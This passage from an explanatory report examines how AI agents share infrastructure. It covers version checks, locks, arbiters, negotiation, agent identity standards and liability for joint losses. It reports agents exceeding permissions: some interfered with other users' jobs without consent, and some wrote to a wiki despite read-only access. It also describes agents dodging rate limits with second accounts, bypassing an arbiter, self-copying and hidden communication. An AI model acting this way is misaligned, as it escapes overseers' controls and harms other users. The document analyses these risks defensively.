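Version checks prevent lost updates, which rate limits don't do. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system called STORM that gives each file a version number, which goes up with every accepted change. An agent receives the number when it reads a file and has to state it when it saves. STORM rejects the save if that file, or any other file the agent has read, has changed since the agent read it. This would also catch the renamed function in the earlier example, where two agents edited different files. After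 a rejection, the agent gets the file's current text, the differences from what it last read and a list of other files that are out of date.

Version checks favour fast agents. Suppose other agents save changes to a file *r* times an hour at random moments, and an agent needs *T* hours between reading and saving. If it has to start again after each rejection,

average number of attempts = exp(*rT*)

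If the file changes six times an hour, an agent that needs one minute per attempt makes 1.1 attempts on average to save its work. One that needs ten minutes makes 2.7, and one that needs half an hour makes 20, which takes ten hours. STORM reduces this problem by briefly reserving the file for an agent after rejecting its save. The reservation also stops two agents from repeatedly invalidating each other's work.

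Many rejections are unnecessary. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) points out that web servers, Kubernetes and Amazon's DynamoDB already offer version checks, and says the open question is which condition to check. A system could reject a save if anything has changed, if something the agent read has changed, or only if a condition the agent's change depends on no longer holds. Suppose the security agent wants to block an unsafe download source, and someone corrects a spelling mistake in the same settings file before it saves. Only the third check would accept the agent's change. But someone has to write a condition for each kind of change, and an incomplete one will let bad changes through.

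A check made when an agent saves also misses agents that only read. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes tests with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in which one agent wrote a ticket and another decided what to do about it. In 3 of 100 sessions, the first agent rewrote the ticket after the second had read it and passed its decision on. The second agent had saved nothing, so the system had no save to reject and the outdated decision stood.

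Locks let only one agent work on an item at a time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* recommends that agents obtain the lock before they read if wasted model use is worse than the lost chance to work together. An agent that can't get the lock then gives up before it has done much work. But a lock with no time limit would stay in place if the agent holding it crashed or that agent's deployer lost interest. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) let each agent in a simulated clinic hold up to four open appointments, and each hold expired automatically after 15 minutes.

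Time limits create a different risk, because an agent that needs 20 minutes loses a 15-minute lock before it saves and might then overwrite the next holder's work. The slow program in the Amazon outage similarly relied on an out-of-date check. So a server with time-limited locks still needs to check the version when an agent saves.

The volunteers could also charge for test runs and raise the price as the server gets busier. Suppose the price equals the delay one more run causes for everyone else. In the earlier queue example, that delay was 12 minutes at 80 arrivals an hour and 3 hours 48 minutes at 95. If agents can run a test elsewhere in 20 minutes, they will use the server until the run time and the charge together are worth 20 minutes to them. Arrivals then settle at about 83 an hour, compared with 97 without the charge. At that rate, a run takes 3.5 minutes and the charge is worth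 16.5 minutes.

If the agents value a minute at 2 cents, they pay 33 cents a run, and the volunteers collect about $27 an hour. The agents are no better off, because the fee offsets the time they save, but the volunteers can afford a bigger server. One drawback is that someone has to handle the payments, a task that put Stenberg off charging for reports to curl. Another is that the security firm can outspend the university group.

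### An arbiter for proposed changes

Rate limits, version checks, locks and charges would all allow the cost-cutting agent to undo the modernising agent's change the next day. An arbiter compares a proposed change with the state of the whole system and can set priorities between agents. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang built one for the two agents in their mobile-network experiment, where the latency agent raised one user's quota and the energy agent lowered the cap on the whole cell. It works as follows:

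1. An agent sends the arbiter a proposal instead of changing the network itself. The proposal states its effect on the shared settings, its priority and how long it remains valid.
2. The arbiter works out what the settings would be after the change. It rejects the proposal if the two users' quotas would add up to more than the cap, if the cap would exceed the cell's 51 blocks of capacity, or if the first user's quota would fall below a minimum.
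3. It rejects the proposal if anyone has changed the same setting in the past 8 seconds. This is slightly longer than a change takes to show up in the agents' measurements, so they can't correct the same error twice.
4. It rejects changes smaller than one block.
5. If proposals that arrive at about the same time conflict, it admits the one with the highest priority. Protecting the first user from delays comes first, then the second user's speed, then energy saving.

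A rejected agent learns which rule it broke, and can take new measurements and try again.

The runs began with quotas of 22 and 18 blocks under a cap of 48. They settled near 26 and 18 under a cap of 44, where the quotas add up to the cap. At that point, the arbiter rejects a larger quota or a lower cap.

The arbiter almost eliminated the swings in the cap, and the second user benefited most. That user's connection fell below the promised speed in 0.3% of measurements, compared with 40% when the agents acted freely. The first user, whom the arbiter was supposed to favour, had delays above the target in 92.9% of measurements, more than in any other set-up and about 10 percentage points more than with no agents. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest letting agents propose a larger quota and a higher cap together, because this arbiter can't process joint proposals.

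The experiment provides little evidence about the timing rule. Across five runs, the arbiter rejected 548 proposals, 537 of them because the quotas would have exceeded the cap. The 8-second pause accounted for 11 rejections, and the minimum size accounted for none. A proposal that broke several rules may have been counted under only one, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang did no runs without the pause, so the pause's contribution is unknown. A simple rule against allocating more than the cap might have produced most of the improvement.

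They also outline a proof that the agents will eventually stop making changes, at a point that respects all the limits. The proof assumes that every admitted change helps the most important unmet goal without harming a more important one, but the arbiter doesn't check this directly. Suppose the volunteers install an arbiter for the server's storage, with a pause of one day between changes. The cost-cutting agent sets the reservation to 80 gigabytes on Monday, the modernising agent sets it to 120 on Tuesday, and this continues indefinitely. Both values fit on the disk and both changes are large enough. The priorities don't prevent this, because they only settle conflicts between proposals that arrive together.

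To end the dispute, someone would have to decide whose mission matters more. The volunteers would then have to either choose limits that rule out one of the two values or have the arbiter store the priority behind the current value.

The arbiter also relies on agents to declare the effects of their changes accurately. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang propose comparing each declared effect with what actually happens and shutting out agents whose declarations prove false, but they haven't tested this. Finally, arbitration works only if every change goes through the arbiter. An agent with direct access to the volunteers' server could bypass it by editing the settings file.

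### Negotiation over the same batteries

Agents that negotiate could agree to raise a quota and a cap together. In their simulated power grid, Poudel and colleagues compared three ways for the cost agent and the reserve agent to settle their dispute over batteries and diesel generators. The agents bargained directly, worked through a mediator agent, or submitted proposals to a fixed procedure. The researchers tested each method 20 times on the same evening hour, when the agents disagreed about both the batteries and the generators.

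The procedure starts from the average of the two agents' first proposals. In each later round, it takes a weighted average of their new proposals, where

weight = distance of the agent's first proposal from the last compromise / distance of its current proposal from the last compromise

An agent that moves closer to the compromise gets more weight, as a reward for flexibility. But with two agents and only one setting, this reward has no effect. Suppose the modernising agent and the cost-cutting agent start at 120 and 80 gigabytes, so the first compromise is 100. They then propose 115 and 90. Their weights are 1.33 and 2, and the new compromise is

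(1.33 × 115 + 2 × 90)/3.33 = 100

The result stays at 100 no matter how much either agent concedes, as long as neither crosses the halfway point. With several settings, agents can concede on the ones that matter less to them. The cost agent gave up most of its diesel power to get more from the batteries, and the final agreements were well away from the halfway point.

Poudel and colleagues scored the outcomes from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible result for that agent.

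| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator agent | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Halfway between first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure makes outcomes more consistent and fairer but less efficient. The average scores support the claim about efficiency, since both agents did better by bargaining directly than under the fixed procedure. The averages don't show a gain in fairness, because the gap between the agents' scores was 0.07 under both direct negotiation and the fixed procedure, and 0.12 with the mediator. But Poudel and colleagues judged fairness trial by trial, and trials that were unfair in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

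Even this negotiation depended on someone with authority over both agents. If the agents hadn't agreed after ten rounds, the procedure imposed its last compromise. The cost agent was also told that it would be excluded in future if it failed to agree. The four deployers at the library have nobody who could make such a threat. Two agents that disagree may also rarely be running at the same time, but an arbiter can handle their proposals separately.

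### One agent for each user or one for everyone

The broadest test of such remedies is *Worse Together*, a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Paliskara and colleagues gave each user in a group a separate agent, then compared the results with those of a single agent serving the whole group. They tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios across four simulated environments, though not every model in every environment. Researchers shared an overnight budget for model use, programmers shared a queue for getting code into a release, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and colleagues or friends shared a food order or a booking.

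The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could send each other messages.

| Environment | One agent for all | One agent per user | What helped most |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Overnight budget | 64% | 30% | A lead agent that ranks jobs by value |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | A clear priority order |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | Stricter booking instructions |
| Group orders and bookings | 88% | 44% | No checkout until the agent has read its messages |

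The percentages measure different things. For the budget and the queue, they are shares of the greatest value the group could have achieved. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving the displaced patient unbooked. For group orders, they are the share of cases in which the final order or booking respected one user's particular request.

The release queue is closest to the library. Each of four users wanted a repair in the next release, but the agents shared one or two test machines and couldn't finish all four in time. The separate agents rarely put the most valuable repairs first. In the hardest scenario, with only one machine, Opus 5 agents achieved 65% of the possible value. Adding a lead agent without further guidance lowered this to 38%. When the original four agents had the release manager's priority order and no lead, they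 achieved 97%.

The same order raised Claude Sonnet 5 from 55% to only 67%. It reached 95% when the instructions also told the agent with the lowest-priority repair to stand down. But Opus 5 did worse with that extra instruction, at 83%, than with the order alone. Each remedy was tested in only four or five runs per scenario, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, writing a priority list takes the volunteers little more work than writing the filing rules that other projects already publish.

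In the budget environment, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good group result can hide bad treatment of individual users.

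A lead agent helped here at every group size. When told to rank jobs strictly by value, it outperformed the single agent in groups of four and eight. But Paliskara and colleagues also told the leads not to split the budget equally, while they asked the single agent only to do its best for everyone, so the leads' advantage may come partly from clearer instructions.

In the clinic, agents often knew that a patient was urgent and still offered a later date or a place on the waiting list. Under new instructions, agents had to give urgent patients a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 agents also did better without private messages, at 81% compared with about 70% with them. Both groups could use the calendar and patients' notes, so agents may need a good shared record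 more than private messages.

The group orders provide the best comparison between a written rule and an enforced one. The agent that placed the order had almost always received the user's request, but often placed the order before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a block on checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the block, 73% of the failed Opus 5 orders succeeded, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Allowing only a lead agent to check out made almost no difference.

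In separate runs, the agents had written house rules, including one that required approval from a person's agent before changing that person's items. The share of requests that agents respected rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. Yet over 90% of the harmful edits to other people's items came before any message from the other agent. The security firm should therefore not rely on its rule to stop and ask, and the volunteers should have the server enforce their most important rules.

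All these agents had tasks with a clear end, so bounded missions alone would not have prevented the failures. The users were simulated, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model, which may have made some remedies work better than they would among independently deployed agents. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that a lead agent isn't always available in systems that arise on their own. To share one agent, the four deployers at the library would have to know about each other and trust whoever ran it.

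### Whether this is ordinary engineering

Agents mostly don't need new tools to share infrastructure. Engineers have spent decades letting independent programs share databases and networks. Version checks of the kind STORM uses go back at least to a 1981 paper by Kung and Robinson, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that the mathematics behind their arbiter isn't new either.

Some of the tools need changes, because an agent loses much more work than an ordinary program when it has to start again. Lyu and colleagues designed a system that repairs the part of an agent's work that a conflict affects, instead of making the agent wait or start again. They report that agents using it can work at the same time and be nearly as accurate as when they take turns, at a similar cost. The system improves an existing method, and other engineers will probably find more improvements.

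Agents differ more from ordinary programs in how they respond to a refusal. An ordinary program retries or stops, as its author specified. An agent can look for another way to reach its goal, and an unbounded mission gives it more time to find one. The OpenAI agents on the German wiki had read-only permission but found a way to write. An explanation that helps a cooperative agent can also help one trying to get around the rule. For example, if the server replies that an account has used its eight runs for the hour, the agent may open a second account.

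Someone also has to install and maintain these tools. The volunteers could do some of this in an evening. If they move the test server's settings file into their code repository and have the server load it from there, Git will reject saves based on an old version. A basic rate limit takes a few lines in the configuration of most web servers. Congestion charges would need a payment system, and an arbiter would need someone to choose the limits and priorities and revise them whenever a new kind of agent arrives. A code-hosting company could build such protections into every project it hosts, but they wouldn't cover the server the volunteers rent themselves.

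## Identifying agents and assigning responsibility

Agents can cause a loss together even if each one follows every rule on the server. Suppose the volunteers' server has 40 gigabytes of free disk space. Over a weekend, the security agent stores 13 gigabytes of files that make the library crash, the modernising agent stores 13 gigabytes of compiled code, and the data-collecting agent stores 13 gigabytes of examples. Each agent first checks that there is enough room for its own files. On Sunday night, the documentation database needs 5 gigabytes to reorganise itself, but only 1 is left, and the database corrupts its files. The volunteers pay a specialist $900 to recover them.

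All three agents' logs show a successful check and a successful save. Any two of the agents would have left 14 gigabytes free, so the loss required all three. No single log shows this, and the logs belong to three organisations that don't know of one another. The server's log lists accounts and file sizes, but an account name like "build-helper-7" doesn't identify who runs the agent.

The volunteers need to know whose agents these are before they can ask anyone for the $900. They need to know what each agent is trying to do to tell which files they can safely delete. They also need a way to reach the deployers and a way to stop the agents. Otherwise, once the volunteers have cleared the disk, the agents will fill the 40 free gigabytes again.

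### Infrastructure outside the agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes meeting such needs with technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents. It compares this to road safety, where training improves drivers, while traffic lights and speed cameras affect everyone on the road. Several of its proposals cover things the volunteers lack.

| What the volunteers need | Proposal | Use after the disk fills |
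|---|---|---|
| Whose agent it is | Identity binding: verify a person or company and link it to the agent | Find the three deployers |
| What it is doing | Agent ID: a record for one running agent, with certified facts such as what data it collects | Decide which files matter |
| How to report a problem | Incident reporting | Tell the deployers what happened |
| How to stop it | Oversight layer: lets a person intervene in the agent's actions | Pause the agents |
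| How to undo its work | Rollback | Restore Friday's files |

An ID should identify a running agent rather than a model, because two copies of the same model can have different users, tools and histories. Identity binding has to link the agent to a person or a company, since an agent is not a legal entity. More than one person or company may be responsible for what an agent does, such as the employee who started it, the manager who reviewed its work and the company that employs them both.

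Other proposals concern how agents interact. A separate channel for agent traffic would let the volunteers shut out agents without shutting out human visitors. A shared way to communicate would let the three agents discuss how to use the disk before they fill it, and a commitment device would enforce any agreement they reached.

Rollback is harder when several agents have used the same system. If the people running it restore Friday's backup, they also lose the corrections that others made on Saturday. They also can't take back anything that an agent has already copied elsewhere.

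Chan and colleagues point out that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas rollbacks and oversight layers help even if few people adopt them. The volunteers could therefore start saving nightly copies of the disk now, but can't create an identity system by themselves.

### Signed requests from web agents

One part of such a system already exists in draft form. Web Bot Auth is a method for signing the requests that agents and crawlers send to websites. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe it in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It works as follows:

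1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address.
2. The agent signs its requests with the private key and includes the address.
3. The server fetches the public key from the address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the server can log, limit or block requests under that address.

A valid signature shows that the sender holds a key published at that address. The volunteers could therefore tell that they were dealing with the same party as last week, without any prior arrangement. But Meunier and Major stress that the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. If a provider signs for all its customers under one address, blocking that address would shut out every customer's agent.

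Signing is also optional, and a deployer with a bad record can abandon one address and set up another. The security firm could use fifty addresses to claim fifty shares of the server. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because the protocol is for honest senders who want websites to recognise them.

Anyone who steals a private key can produce valid signatures. The provider can only remove the matching public key from its published list, and servers may keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the list. Even without the key, someone who intercepts a request may be able to reuse its signature on the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

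Deployers can also let agents share credentials. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reports a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that organisations deploying agents risk returning to this practice. If fifty agents share one key, the volunteers can't tell from the signatures which one filled the disk.

Identifiers can also reduce privacy, because if an agent uses the same one everywhere, websites can combine their records and infer its user's interests. Meunier and Major therefore advise against keys that identify an individual and permanent identifiers that work across the whole web, unless they are strictly necessary. This advice conflicts with the volunteers' wish to recognise an agent for months. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the deployer's identity and release it only to authorised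 parties, for example for legal action. The volunteers would still need the intermediary's help to recover $900.

### Standards and adoption in late 2026

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative does not require anyone to identify an agent.

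NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the same month, raises basic questions, such as what an agent's identity should include, whether it should change with each task and how to revoke an agent's keys. In October, Booth (2026) introduced NIST's ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity that others can trace to whoever launched it, minimal and temporary permissions, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST received more than 600 responses to the concept paper and acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles. Demonstrations for businesses and consumers are still to come.

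Request signing is at a similarly early stage. The Web Bot Auth draft became a working-group document in September and is not yet a standard. Meunier and Major mention deployments that still use an older format, so some agents already sign their requests. But they say that most web requests are unsigned, and a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person or an agent.

Agent identification is further along in payments. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets an agent buy things with its user's card and shows the shop and the banks that an agent made the purchase. Card networks already have customers whose identities are known, contracts with the other parties and income from transactions, none of which the volunteers have.

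Incident guidance also leaves out the volunteers. NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for cases where agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as shutting down the unwanted behaviour and notifying the government. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices would not cover three ordinary agents that fill a disk while doing what their deployers asked.

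### When no agreement binds the deployers

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute framework funded by the Australian government, gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong when agents from different organisations meet. It distinguishes three situations by the rules that any two agents are sure to share: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations accept common rules, or the agents meet in an open environment with no common authority, as they do in the library.

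The table applies their analysis to five kinds of control.

| Control | One organisation | Common rules | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing an action | Internal logs | A shared identity standard | Nobody can require agents to have an identity |
| Stopping agents | The owner stops them all | Each member stops its own | Nobody can enforce a general shutdown |
| Withdrawing permission | A central login system | A shared system, if agents check it | No reliable way to tell everyone |
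| Undoing actions | Internal recovery | Cooling-off periods and a dispute process | Separate operators would have to coordinate |
| Testing | The whole system | Joint tests | The other agents are unknown |

Common rules don't always work either. In an invented example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a purchase above the new one. The company can use the marketplace's dispute process, but the volunteers have no such process, and their only evidence is a list of account names.

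Short-lived credentials partly solve the problem of withdrawing permission. If a credential expires after a day, a server that can't check for withdrawals will accept a withdrawn one for half a day on average. But an agent that runs for a year needs 365 credentials, and Reid and colleagues consider frequent renewal a poor fit for long-running agents.

Open environments also create new risks, partly because language models are poor at spotting deception. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which deceivers won a social game 70% of the time, although the game is roughly balanced when competent people play. One party can also pose as many separate ones. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 agents each. A reputation system that counted recommendations from accounts would be easy to manipulate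 there.

Public tools are another risk, because a faulty or malicious tool can affect agents whose deployers have no connection. Agents increasingly write these tools themselves. Reid and colleagues cite AISI research that found signs of AI authorship in 6% of MCP servers in early 2025 and 62% a year later. They also warn that agents could keep copying themselves after their task ends, come to communicate in ways people can't read, or gain lasting control over registries and reputation scores.

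No one has yet observed agents reshaping or taking over shared infrastructure on a large scale. The framework is based on published research and interviews with companies, not on measurements of how often these failures occur. It does not cover encounters between personal agents when no organisation governs either one.

Reid and colleagues advise deployers to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. This assumption is sensible when an agent decides whether to run an unknown agent's code or follow instructions in its output. But it would be dangerous to lock unknown agents out on that basis, because mutual suspicion started the fights in Anthropic's migration experiment.

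Joint testing could reveal some of these problems in advance, but it needs agents from several developers. In a 2025 essay, the peace research institute SIPRI found no framework that required or even enabled AI companies to test how their agents behave together. It called for neutral test environments where models from different companies can interact.

### Who should pay for a joint loss

The case for charging deployers is that they choose the missions and benefit from the work. A deployer that had to pay for the volunteers' reading time, for example, would have a reason to stop its agent at three proposals instead of forty. But someone who rents a personal AI assistant for $20 a month may be unable to foresee a loss or pay for it, and the volunteers would have to find that person before charging them.

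Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. After the disk failure, each deployer could blame the other two.

Developers are easier to find than deployers and usually richer. They can also correct a flaw in every copy of an agent at once, while thousands of deployers would each have to work around it. But developers don't choose the agents' missions and can't see the volunteers' disk.

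The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for certain damage from defects, even without negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 6, this damage includes the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally, so two hobbyists might be able to recover the $900, but they couldn't claim for the evenings they spent reading reports.

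Claimants would first have to show that an agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. An agent that checks for free space before saving a file may well meet that standard. Article 7 tells courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that can be expected to be used with the product. It is doubtful whether that includes strangers' agents on the same server.

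One can also argue that the infrastructure's owner should bear the loss, because the owner can sometimes prevent it most easily. The volunteers could have set a limit of 10 gigabytes per account in a few minutes, and that would have left enough space for the database. This argument is good for a hosting company with paid staff, but weaker for two volunteers who didn't invite the agents and would have had to guess which resource the agents would exhaust next. If nobody can identify the deployers, though, the volunteers bear the loss anyway.

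Users of the library might also suffer losses, but they generally couldn't claim against the volunteers under the EU directive, which exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Sharing the loss avoids having to choose a single culprit. Under Article 12 of the directive, a victim can recover the full amount from any one of several liable businesses. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and one shot injured his eye, but it was unclear whose. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. Both hunters had been careless and were in court, whereas the volunteers may be unable to prove carelessness or name the defendants, even though they know that all three agents contributed to the loss.

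Equal shares can also give deployers too little reason to be careful. Suppose any one of the three deployers could have prevented the $900 loss by renting storage for $400. Each expects to pay a third of the loss, so renting storage would save it only $300, and none of them does. If each had to pay the full $900, each would have enough reason to rent storage, but all three might do so when one would be enough. If none did, they would pay $2,700 in total for a $900 loss.

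A developer-funded compensation fund could pay victims even when nobody can identify the agents. But it would charge careful developers for careless ones' mistakes, unless contributions depended on each developer's record.

Charging deployers first is probably best, because they can narrow the mission before any harm occurs. A company that runs agents for customers could pay instead if it can't or won't identify the customer. That would give it a reason to verify identities, which the volunteers can't do themselves. This fallback wouldn't cover agents that people run on their own computers, because no such company is involved.

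### Who would pay for protection

Liability compensates for a loss after it happens, and a $900 claim may not be worth a lawsuit. Preventing the loss takes regular work. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet. Her conditions apply to a software library's server capacity and its volunteers' time because, unlike its code, both can run out.

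| Ostrom's condition | At the library |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and who may use it | Fails: anyone can open an account |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions | Fails: agents use the server without helping to run it |
| Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | Fails: deployers may not know the library exists |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Partly met: logs exist, but nobody has time to read them |
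| Penalties that start small and increase | Fails: a banned agent can return under a new name |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Fails: every dispute goes to two tired volunteers |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to make rules | Mostly met: the volunteers can set rules for their server |
| Larger systems have several connected levels of organisation | Partly met: the code-hosting site polices accounts, but not the server |

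Reliable identifiers would make it easier to limit access and impose penalties, and software could do some of the monitoring. But neither would give deployers a reason to look after the library. The farmers who shared an irrigation system depended on it and expected to still be there the next year, whereas the security firm's agent can move to another library when this one breaks down.

Thousands of programs depend on the library, but the company behind each one gains too little to pay for the library's protection. Suppose that protection costs $2,000 a year and is worth $5 a year to each of 4,000 companies. Together they would gain $20,000, but none would spend $2,000 to gain $5. A single company that gained $3,000 might pay for everyone. Otherwise the companies need some way to collect small contributions, and curl's appeal during its July pause suggests that asking for them is not enough.

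Developers could collect the money more easily because they already bill their customers. A charge of 10 cents a month on a million agents would raise $1.2 million a year, enough to protect 600 such libraries. Deployers would then help pay for what their agents use, as Ostrom's second condition requires. But someone would have to choose the 600 and could easily overlook small, little-known libraries.

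Reid and colleagues cite Let's Encrypt as a model for issuing agent identities. It issues free certificates that let browsers verify websites, and by automating this it made secure connections nearly universal. No comparable issuer exists for agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body might create one with government funding, but none has taken this on. An automated issuer could serve every library at little extra cost. Deciding which of two agents' changes should stand requires someone who knows the particular library, so that work would have to be done separately for each one.
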